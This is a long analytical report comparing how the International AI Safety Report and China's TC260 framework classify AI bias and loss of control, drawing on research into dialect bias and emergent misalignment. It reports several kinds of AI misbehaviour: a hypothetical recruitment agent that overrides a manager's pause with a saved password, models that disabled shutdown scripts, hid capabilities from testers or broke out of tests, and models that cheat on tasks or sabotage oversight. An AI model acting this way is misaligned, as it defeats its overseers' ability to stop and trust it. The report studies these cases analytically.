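- systemic risks: job losses, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, and violations of privacy and copyright

Malicious use requires someone who wants to do harm. A malfunction is a system's unintended failure, and systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, even if each system works properly. Privacy fits this scheme badly, because a model that leaks a user's data has malfunctioned as clearly as one that invents facts.

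EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The EU's Code of Practice therefore classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, whereas the International AI Safety Report classifies it as a malfunction.

The International AI Safety Report covers bias and loss of control in adjacent sections under malfunctions. They share that heading because either can happen without anyone intending harm. The experts did not suggest that they were equally likely or serious. Bengio counted biased outputs among the harms that were "already well established", and reported that general-purpose systems often showed bias by race, gender, age, disability or political opinion. The experts called loss of control hypothetical and broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause it. They disagreed about how likely it was over the next several years.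 Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the probability was modest but the possible harm was severe enough to deserve attention.

The International AI Safety Report divides false information by intent, as the UK government's 2023 paper does. It classes invented facts as a malfunction and deliberate deception as malicious use.

The experts recommended no policies but did assess technical remedies. They found that methods for reducing bias were improving, but no combination fully solved the problem, and the methods could conflict with accuracy or privacy. For example, an employer checking whether its software treats ethnic groups equally needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive information.

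### Why the 2026 edition dropped bias

The second edition, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, keeps the three categories but has no section on bias. According to a footnote, its scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It still classifies loss of control and invented facts as malfunctions, the latter now under "reliability challenges", and deliberate deception as malicious use. It also still covers harms short of catastrophe, including job losses, and adds a section on human autonomy, which discusses weaker critical thinking and attachment to AI companions.

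Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons for the change. First, they wanted to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Evidence about these risks is thin, so policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave society unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, and a careful review of the evidence is most useful where it is sharpest. Second, they wanted to complement other assessments of AI's broader effects, such as the United Nations scientific panel's.

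The first reason oddly implies that the better researchers document a harm, the less it belongs in the report. The report also didn't apply this reason strictly, since it kept scams and non-consensual sexual images, which it described as well documented. The science of bias was also unfinished. A year earlier, Bengio had reported that new research was finding subtler forms of it.

The second reason is more convincing. It resembles the UK government's reason in 2023 and the EU drafters' reason in 2025 for leaving bias to others. In this case the other body, the UN panel, partly covered the subject in its 2026 report, which discussed the imbalances that models learn from their training data.

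The UK's AI Security Institute, which provides part of the report's secretariat, stopped focusing on bias in February 2025, as planning for the second edition began. The timing alone doesn't show that the institute influenced the report's scope. The writers had full discretion over the content, and in his foreword Bengio attributes the change in scope to extensive consultation.

### How China's framework sorts risks

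National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes the Chinese framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* divided risks into two groups by source. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, including its models, data and computing equipment. Application risks come from how people use it. Version 2.0 added a third group, derivative risks, for wider effects on employment, ethics and society. Version 3.0 (2026) keeps the three groups and gives much more space to AI agents and robots.

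All three versions list bias as an inherent risk. In version 3.0 it appears under algorithms, where TC260 attributes it to the features and weights that designers choose, and to training data of poor quality or little variety. Three entries under data add biased training material, careless labelling that amplifies prejudice, and synthetic data (training data generated by another model) that accumulates existing bias. Invented facts, or "hallucinations", are also an inherent risk, because a model that makes statistical judgements can never be completely reliable.

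Version 1.0 of China's framework put loss of control last in a short list of ethical risks of using AI, which also included worsening social discrimination. It therefore grouped loss of control with bias, as the International AI Safety Report did, but under ethics rather than malfunctions. Version 2.0 moved loss of control to the derivative risks and added its prevention to the framework's general principles. Version 3.0 still treats escape from human control as a derivative risk, but also describes earlier stages of the problem in the other two groups of risks.

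| Document | Biased output | Invented facts | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| International report, January 2025 | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| International report, February 2026 | No section | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| China's framework 1.0, September 2024 | Inherent risk; social discrimination is an ethical risk of use | Inherent risk | Ethical risk of use |
| China's framework 2.0, September 2025 | Inherent risk; social discrimination is a derivative risk | Inherent risk | Derivative risk |
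| China's framework 3.0, September 2026 | Inherent risk | Inherent risk | Derivative risk, with earlier stages in the other groups |

Those earlier stages form a chain. A model that hasn't properly learned its developer's rules may seek access it was never given (an inherent risk). A company connects that model to an agent with more permissions than the job needs (an application risk). The agent then attacks a computer system because that helps it finish an otherwise legitimate task (another application risk). If nobody can stop it, the derivative risk has occurred. A developer, a deployer or a security team could break the chain at different points.

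However, TC260 groups risks only partly by cause. "Derivative" describes how far a harm reaches, and an escape from control would come from the same model flaws that TC260 lists under inherent risks.

Some entries reflect the interests of the Chinese state. TC260 lists as a supply-chain risk the possibility that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips and software. It also warns that bad training data can lead a model to produce illegal information, which in China includes some political speech. Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's focus on controlling content as "unwavering". A Chinese measure against harmful content can therefore suppress an accurate account of a protest as well as an invented one. A regulator elsewhere would have to decide what the entry should cover before copying it.

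### What the framework recommends, and whom it binds

The framework pairs its risks with technical measures and adds measures for governments, companies and users. In version 1.0, TC260 advised developers and service providers to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health. To address false content, it recommended technology that identifies untrue outputs and more research on detecting AI-generated material.

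Version 1.0 offered less on loss of control. It advised that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other areas affecting public safety should have effective emergency controls. This advice could help a power company shut down a faulty system, but not a laboratory whose unreleased model breaks out of a test. Version 3.0 calls more broadly for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for work on international norms for catastrophic risks. It also has an appendix with a separate risk management framework for agents, which is nine pages long in Chinese, three times the length of the appendix on grading risks.

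None of this is compulsory, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Officials may therefore still expect companies to take the framework's precautions.

Other Chinese rules do bind companies, and they covered bias and false content before loss of control. Since August 2023, interim measures have required companies offering generative AI to the public to take effective steps against discrimination, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content. SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for these services, took effect in November 2025 and includes discriminatory content among its main risks. The standard is formally voluntary, but it gives companies and officials a common way to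 judge whether a service meets the compulsory rules.

*网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reports that China's standards administration ordered work in July 2026 on a mandatory national standard for the safety of agent applications. It also reports that the government's planning agency promised to speed up a general AI law. China has thus approached loss of control and discrimination in the opposite order from the American states, whose frontier laws bind developers on loss of control but not on discrimination.

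In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, says that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Another expert says the intended system would combine companies' own assessments, outside verification and official spot checks.

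### A recruitment agent that fails in two ways

Suppose a company builds a recruitment agent on a general-purpose model to read applications, rank them and email the candidates. The agent ranks women below equally qualified men. When a manager notices and pauses the agent, it finds a saved password, logs back in and sends the remaining rejections.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treats the biased ranking as a malfunction with strong evidence behind it and only partial remedies. The 2026 edition does not assess it. China's framework treats it as an inherent risk, and the company can check the possible sources one by one. The designers may have given weight to a proxy for gender, such as a career break. The training data could have come from past decisions that favoured men, or the people who labelled the data may have shared that preference. Each source suggests a different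 repair. But TC260 cites no studies of how common each fault is or how well each repair works, so the company would need the scientific literature to decide where to start.

The second failure looks more like loss of control, but the company can still change the password or switch off the server. It therefore does not meet the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". They would treat the incident as a reliability problem, which is more dangerous in agents because the harm may be done before a person can step in. TC260's framework covers the incident more exactly. Version 3.0 describes models that break rules to complete a task, take permissions without authorisation or refuse a user's instructions, and it has a separate entry for agents with excessive access.

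The two documents also use different kinds of evidence about loss of control. The International AI Safety Report reviews research published up to December 2025, including findings that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It does not cover the intrusions that American companies disclosed the following summer. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework came after those disclosures, and a short box in it mentions industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test into real systems. The box is more current but much less detailed, with no failure rates or test conditions.

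Hu Naying (2026) reports in *AI越界警示* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has since reproduced some of this behaviour. Under certain test conditions, leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu, who helps run the academy's work on AI safety governance, cautions that such incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control or conscious, and that some tests switched off the safeguards used in public products.

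Hu also recommends remedies that would have stopped the recruitment agent. Companies should limit a model's permissions rather than only instructing it not to exceed its authority, for example by disconnecting the network instead of just telling the model not to use the internet. They should also be able to interrupt an agent, revoke its access and trace who was responsible. A person should confirm each step of actions involving money, important data or production equipment. These controls work even if nobody knows why the model misbehaved, but they would not have prevented the biased ranking, which the agent produced within its authority.

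### Sorting by cause and by severity

Classifying failures by cause shows who can fix them. The recruitment company can secure the password it left where the agent could find it, while the model's developer is better placed to train the model to respect a pause. If both failures were listed only as "minor harm", readers couldn't tell who can fix each one.

Classifying by cause also lets investigators learn from small failures, because small and large cases of the same fault share a category. The agent's return after the pause kills nobody and destroys no property, so it falls far below the thresholds in the American state laws. The same tendency could be deadly in an agent that controls industrial machinery. The state laws allow some of this learning by requiring reports of certain incidents below the catastrophic threshold.

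The International AI Safety Report's headings do not show the scale of each risk. A wrong answer about a tax deadline and the permanent loss of human control are both classed as malfunctions, and the heading does not indicate which of them justifies keeping a model off the market. Section length is no guide either. In the 2025 edition, environmental risks take up eleven pages, loss of control ten and bias eight.

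Severity is also a more useful basis than cause for emergency planning. If a dangerous pathogen spreads, hospitals need the same beds and vaccines whether a terrorist used a chatbot to make it or an AI system acted alone. A list organised by cause nonetheless puts the first case under malicious use and the second under malfunctions.

China's framework tries to use both methods. Since version 2.0 it has included graded levels of risk, as CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* notes. In version 3.0 the grade depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. At the 2-point gap in the earlier hiring example, a small firm with 400 applicants from the disadvantaged group would wrongly reject 8 more of them, and a national platform with 5 million would wrongly reject 100,000 more. Both systems have the same fault and need the same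 repair, but there is a much stronger case for an outside audit of the platform's system before it is switched on.

Grading by use works less well for a model that has no users yet. The Claude intrusions of 2026 happened during tests, when the scale of use was tiny and the setting was supposed to be a simulation, so only the intelligence factor would have raised the grade. Hu proposes grading models by capability and potential harm, and extending risk management to research and testing. This would work for loss of control, but it could give a low grade to a simple hiring tool that affects millions of people, so a regulator that wants to cover both risks probably needs two scales.

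### Does a broad list set priorities?

Critics object that broad lists give readers no reason to address one risk before another. Version 3.0 of China's framework has 17 entries for inherent risks, from invented facts to faulty chips, and also covers the risks of using AI. A company with enough staff to deal properly with five of these risks could choose the five easiest and still claim to be following the framework. Governments have limited staff too, as the EU's AI Office has found.

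Scientists writing a survey have a good reason not to rank the harms they list. Their job is to establish what is known, and ranking harms also requires value judgements, such as how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. A ranking would also need a probability for loss of control, on which the experts disagreed widely. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) even included some malicious uses that might not yet be serious risks, to give a comprehensive overview. A minister who reads that the evidence for a risk is weak can spend less on it. If the report had left the risk out, the minister could not tell whether the scientists had examined it and found little or had never looked.

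This answer became less complete in 2026. By concentrating on emerging risks, Bengio and colleagues set a priority, at least for the attention of the experts involved. They chose those risks because they thought a review would add most there, and they didn't claim that bias mattered less. But a government that relies on the International AI Safety Report as its main summary of AI risks now has to look elsewhere for information on bias, and it may not do so if it is busy.

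The defence is weaker for China's framework, because guidance is supposed to help people decide what to do. TC260 can reply that the right order of priorities depends on the reader. A recruitment platform should probably start with biased data and a robot maker with physical safety, so a single ranking would mislead most readers. Version 3.0 accordingly has separate guidelines for those who develop models, deploy applications, run them and use them. Its grading principles also help a company identify which of its systems need the most protection. They are less useful to a government deciding whether to fund testing for discrimination or work on containing agents, since a widely used hiring tool and a highly capable agent can both receive a high grade for different reasons.

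## Do bias and loss of control have common causes?

The strongest technical reason for putting bias and loss of control in one framework is that they may have the same cause. In a single sentence of its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government wrote that discrimination by a biased model can be seen as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. If the two harms do have the same cause, the same research could reduce both, and it would make little sense to assign them to different institutions.

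Two harms can both be unintended without having the same cause. Two drivers can crash by accident, one because of worn brakes and the other because of ice, and new brakes would have prevented only the first crash. Researchers can test whether bias and loss of control have a common cause. If they do, training that makes a model more discriminatory should also make it more likely to resist human control, and a remedy for one fault should reduce the other.

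### What alignment includes

*The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* also treats social bias as a form of the alignment problem, but it defines alignment more broadly than the UK government did. It counts a system as misaligned if it achieves its goal in ways that society finds unacceptable. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool to find people who resemble an employer's current staff, who are mostly men, and the tool does so. It is working as its developer intended, so it is misaligned only under the broader definition. That definition makes it easier to call bias an alignment problem, but we learn less about causes from it, because it covers anything a model does that society rejects.

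The way developers train models provides a more concrete link. Nobody can review every answer, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American English and mainstream American English. The reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for the African American English texts, and often gave those texts lower scores. A developer who used these reward models to make a model more helpful could also make it prejudiced.

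An imperfect score can also teach a model to cheat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In both cases the developer rewarded something other than what it wanted, so the specification problem from the 2023 paper is a common factor. But the errors in the score are different, so correcting the reward model's treatment of dialect would not stop the main model from cheating on code.

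### Prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that ordinary training leaves some bias in place. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English, and never mentioned race. One set paired 2,019 tweets with standard English translations that had the same meaning. The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to words like "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word.

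The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These results show that dialect alone could change a decision, but they don't estimate real injustice because no court works like this.

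Hofmann and colleagues then looked at two things that might have solved the problem. Larger models understood African American English better and expressed less prejudice when asked about African Americans directly, yet they showed more prejudice against the dialect. (The largest size class contained only one model, so the trend is less secure at that end.) Training on human feedback had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had received such training, and rated the words each model associated with African Americans from −2, very negative, to 2, very positive:

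| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans directly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first improvement was statistically significant and the second was not. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers know about open racism and train against it, while common feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

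People who worry about loss of control fear that a model could similarly learn to accept being shut down in the situations its trainers test but behave differently elsewhere. The dialect study supports the general point that training can correct the answers people check and leave a related tendency intact. It does not show a model resisting its training. The researchers say the prejudice survived because nobody had trained against it.

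Alignment training can make a hidden bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares Llama 3 models before and after alignment training, using prompts in which "black" and "white" could refer to race or to colour. The trained models were 52.2% less likely to interpret the words as race. That made stereotyped answers more likely, apparently because a model that doesn't detect race can't detect that it is applying a racial stereotype. The paper proposes making models more aware of race. If bias and other kinds of misalignment had one simple cause, alignment training should not worsen bias while reducing the others.

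### Dialect prejudice in newer models

Models newer than GPT-4 show the same prejudice. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about matched texts. All 19 were less likely to call a text professional if it was in African American English, by an average of 77 percentage points, and less likely to consider its writer hireable, by an average of about 31 points.

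Törnberg's second experiment varied names, and the hiring result reversed. When texts differed only in the name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors most often look for. An employer that tested its software only by changing the names on résumés could therefore conclude that the software was not biased against Black applicants, even though it might mark down those who write in a dialect.

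The size of the dialect gap may be exaggerated. Törnberg's figures for hiring rest on only 15 pairs of short texts, with features of the dialect inserted systematically. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes, and a real job application would probably contain few of them.

However, a test that shows a model one text at a time may understate dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects grew when the models rated both dialect versions of a tweet together, which is closer to how an employer draws up a shortlist. Kondapally and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to give both versions the same scores. The training reduced the bias for some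 traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it compared two.

Models differ in whether they prefer standard English or African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a test in which six models chose how to continue a text written in the dialect. Microsoft's Phi-4 switched to standard English 59.9% of the time, while Google's Gemma-3 stayed with the dialect 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no preference. Standard English was still the more predictable continuation for all six, so Gemma-3 may have the same underlying expectation despite its choices. But the difference between models suggests that developers can affect this bias with fairly ordinary decisions about data and training, without first solving alignment in general.

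### One bad habit that spreads

The evidence that points most directly to a common cause comes from a different line of research. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unexplained security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned in the same way, gave misaligned answers about half the time.

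Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they used several control experiments to narrow down the explanation:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so programming exercises alone were not responsible.
- Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests did not show the same effect, although they did comply with such requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for it (for a class on security, for example), did not show it either.

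The last result suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code. The effect also appeared in a model that had received no alignment training, so alignment training can't be its only cause.

Racist ideology and hostility to human control appeared together after training that mentioned neither. But praising Nazis is open racism, and the dialect studies show that a model can lose its open racism and keep the hidden kind. The hostility to humans was also only verbal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse rather than directed at a goal, and warn that their tests may not predict practical harm. An AI system would have to pursue a goal consistently to take control from people, which is different from giving alarming answers to a fifth of the questions.

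Wang and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair, and got the same broad misalignment. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler patterns called features, to find which features had become more active. The most important one is normally active on text by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Plausibly, a model learns many characters from its training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villainous one that also behaves badly in other ways.

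If the toxic persona feature also made a model prejudiced, developers could watch that one feature for early signs of both bias and loss of control. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the researchers' ordinary tests detected any misalignment. But Wang and colleagues found that different features controlled different behaviours. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which came from features linked to sarcasm. Their main test also counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so it would probably have missed a model that politely ranked women below equally qualified men.

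A few hundred examples of good answers removed nearly all the misalignment, even when the examples were about health and the original bad training was about code. Dialect prejudice has persisted through far more training than that. This is evidence against the two having a common cause, although nobody has tried both kinds of corrective training on the same model.

### Discrimination and hostility to oversight in the same models

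In the most direct test so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured both tendencies after the same training. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and scored the resulting 104 models on eight behaviours, including discrimination and "anti-human sentiment".

The discrimination test has 400 scenarios, each with a question that can't be answered from the information given. For example, the question might be which of two people of different religions stole something, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The anti-human test has 402 questions, many of them about whether the model wants to gain power, avoid monitoring or replace human oversight.

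Some models already behave badly before fine-tuning and so have less room to get worse. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure the change as a share of the room left:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model discriminates in 10% of answers before the training and 40% after, the shift is 0.30 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.33. The averages over all datasets were as follows.

| Model | Released | Shift in discrimination | Shift in anti-human sentiment |
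|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | December 2025 | 0.698 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 0.333 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.245 | 0.235 |
| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 0.224 | 0.254 |
| Gemma-3-12B | March 2025 | 0.207 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.170 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

The two shifts had a correlation of about 0.93 across the eight models. None of the training was meant to teach discrimination, and fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. These results support the common-cause argument.

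The correlation is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems, because some models are easier to change than others. A model that learns quickly from bad examples will get worse at many things at once, just as a student who misses a month of school may fall behind in both French and chemistry. Separating the behaviours requires comparing models with the same overall level of misalignment, and such models often differed on individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical scores on the eight questions used in earlier research. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Deception accounted for most of the largest differences, and discrimination for 21% of them.

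Training on insecure code, for example, had made GPT-4o misaligned, but the average misalignment rate across these eight open-weight models was 0.00 on the old questions. Discrimination still shifted by 0.18. A developer who checked only for answers about ruling the world would have missed that shift.

Results on the discrimination test could also reflect weaker reading, because a model that has become worse at reading may fail to notice that a question has no answer, and guess. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shifts, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability. Domingues and colleagues think lost ability does not explain the results overall, but they can't rule it out. They also trained each combination only once.

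It is too early to conclude from the two newest models that developers have solved the problem. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, which may explain why almost nothing changed. Gemma-4-31B still became considerably more deceptive. However, the low figures do not fit well with Betley and colleagues' finding that more capable models were more susceptible.

A model can also become biased without any bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on answers that were appropriate in their original setting but would be wrong in another. Failure rates on tests of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model, and privacy failures also rose. The models had applied what they learned in settings where it was wrong. The toxic persona is an unlikely explanation, because the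 data contained no harmful character for them to imitate.

That kind of error could also matter for loss of control, since an agent might learn to work around obstacles in a programming exercise and then do the same to a security barrier. But this cause is so general that it would also explain minor faults, such as badly formatted dates. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more to prompts that share the training data's type of task than to prompts that share its subject. If that holds widely, developers will need separate tests for a hiring tool that ranks people and an agent that operates computers, even when both run on the same model.

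### When "unbiased" has several meanings

All these experiments assume the researcher knows which answer is fair. That is reasonable for paired résumés and for texts that mean the same thing. Knowing which answer is fair is much harder when a tool has to choose among real applicants from groups with different shares of qualified people.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a type of job. In group A, 50% are qualified, compared with 20% in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B could afford the training. In both groups, 80% of the applicants a tool selects are qualified (its precision), and it selects 80% of the qualified applicants (its true positive rate).

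| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| True positive rate | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. The developer hasn't made a mistake. The false positive rate follows from the other numbers:

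false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × q ÷ (1 − q),

where q is the share of the group that is qualified. If q differs between the groups and the first two measures are equal, the third cannot be equal, unless the tool makes no false positive errors or never selects a qualified person. The developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by selecting another 120 unqualified people, but then only 160 of the 320 selected would be qualified, and precision for that group would fall to 50%.

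The tool selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.4, which is far below the 0.8 that American employers treat as a warning sign. To select the same share of each group, 350 people from each, it would have to accept at least 150 unqualified applicants from group B and reject at least 150 qualified ones from group A.

The measure that matters most depends on the use. In hiring, a false positive gives somebody an interview they might not have earned. If the same tool looked for benefit fraud, a false positive would put an innocent person under investigation, and a rate four times as high in one group would be a serious injustice. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which kind of tool its customers will build. More training can't settle which measure to use, because somebody first has to decide what to train for. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*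 makes the same point about alignment in general, where the difficulty is deciding "where" to guide AI systems as well as how.

This is a good argument against treating all discrimination as a technical fault, but it doesn't cover the gaps found with paired résumés, which a developer can test for without knowing where the model will be used. The same is usually true of dialect bias, though an employer has more reason to care about standard English when hiring a copy editor than when hiring a warehouse worker.

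Loss of control involves fewer choices of this sort than bias does. People may disagree about who should have the authority to stop a model, such as the developer, the customer or a government, but hardly anyone thinks the model should resist an order from whoever has it. A laboratory working on reliable shutdown therefore has a fairly clear target, whereas a fair hiring tool also needs an employer, a court or a legislature to decide what counts as fair.

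### From small harms to lost control

Even if bias and loss of control have separate causes inside a model, one could still lead to the other through the way people use AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about risks of human extinction or permanent collapse in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are sudden catastrophes such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms weaken political and economic institutions until a shock they could once have survived brings them down. On this view, discrimination and manipulation by AI could be early parts of a catastrophe even though no single case comes close to one.

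Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a related process that needs no final shock. Together with the UK government's account of how people might hand over control, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations give decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective than people, even when they know it has faults.
2. Competition makes it costly for others to hold back, and users tend to trust the systems more than they should.
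3. The economy comes to depend on AI, so restoring human control gets more expensive.
4. Governments and companies need people less as workers and taxpayers, and so have less reason to respond to them.
5. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and can no longer use one to correct the others.

In an invented example of the third step, a company saves £1 million a year by replacing its recruiters with software, but the software is biased and costs it £1.2 million a year in compensation, a net loss of £200,000 a year. If the company can bring the recruiters back for £400,000, it recovers that money in two years. Ten years later, the recruiters have left, the company has rebuilt its other systems around the software, and going back would cost £5 million. Recovering that would take 25 years, so the company may keep a tool it knows is unfair.

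Bias modestly supports the first step of this argument, because it shows that organisations sometimes keep using systems that harm people. But a perfectly fair hiring tool would replace just as many recruiters and create the same dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because the pressure comes from competition. If they are right, the technical and social arguments for a single framework rely on different causes, since the technical argument depends on models doing something their developers didn't intend and the social argument would apply even without that.

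The last step is the weakest. A society can still have control when a company can't afford to go back, since a legislature can ban the software or make every competitor bear the same cost. The loss would be permanent only if these political remedies failed too. Past scandals over biased software led to lawsuits and new rules, which gives some reason to doubt that small harms simply pile up. The reply is that such corrections depend on voters, journalists and officials, and that AI could weaken all of them at once. Nobody has measured how close any country is to a point of no return, or shown that one exists.

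Published disagreement about the gradual route to loss of control is mostly about how likely it is, as with loss of control in general. In 2023 the UK government compared this route to climate change, which has been hard to stop even though many people can see it happening.

Some precautions would help whichever side is right. An employer that keeps enough recruiters to review its hiring software's rejections is more likely to notice if the software marks down applicants who use a particular dialect, and can keep hiring if it switches the software off. Those recruiters couldn't help if an unreleased model broke out of a laboratory test, because the developer's staff are in charge there.

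## Does attention to catastrophe displace attention to present harms?

Two harms with separate causes can still compete for the same officials, grants and newspaper space. Many people who work on bias and misinformation believe that talk of catastrophe distracts governments from harms that are already happening. Some people who work on extreme risks worry that long lists of social harms dilute their work. But both groups may be gaining attention and funding if interest in AI is growing overall.

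### The distraction argument

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics, made the argument bluntly in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in early 2024. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They wanted policy to be based on research into such harms. They thought too much of the research on powerful AI came from companies that would not let outsiders check it, and that this research directed regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

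Their dismissal of AI "going rogue" as a fantasy looks weaker since models broke into real computer systems in 2026. But the distraction argument doesn't depend on that dismissal, because a real danger can also take attention away from another. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, describing companies' warnings as a way of drawing attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

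A June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, explained how the distraction might work. The idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said their open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The computer scientist Mark Riedl gave a simpler reason, that research money and attention are limited.

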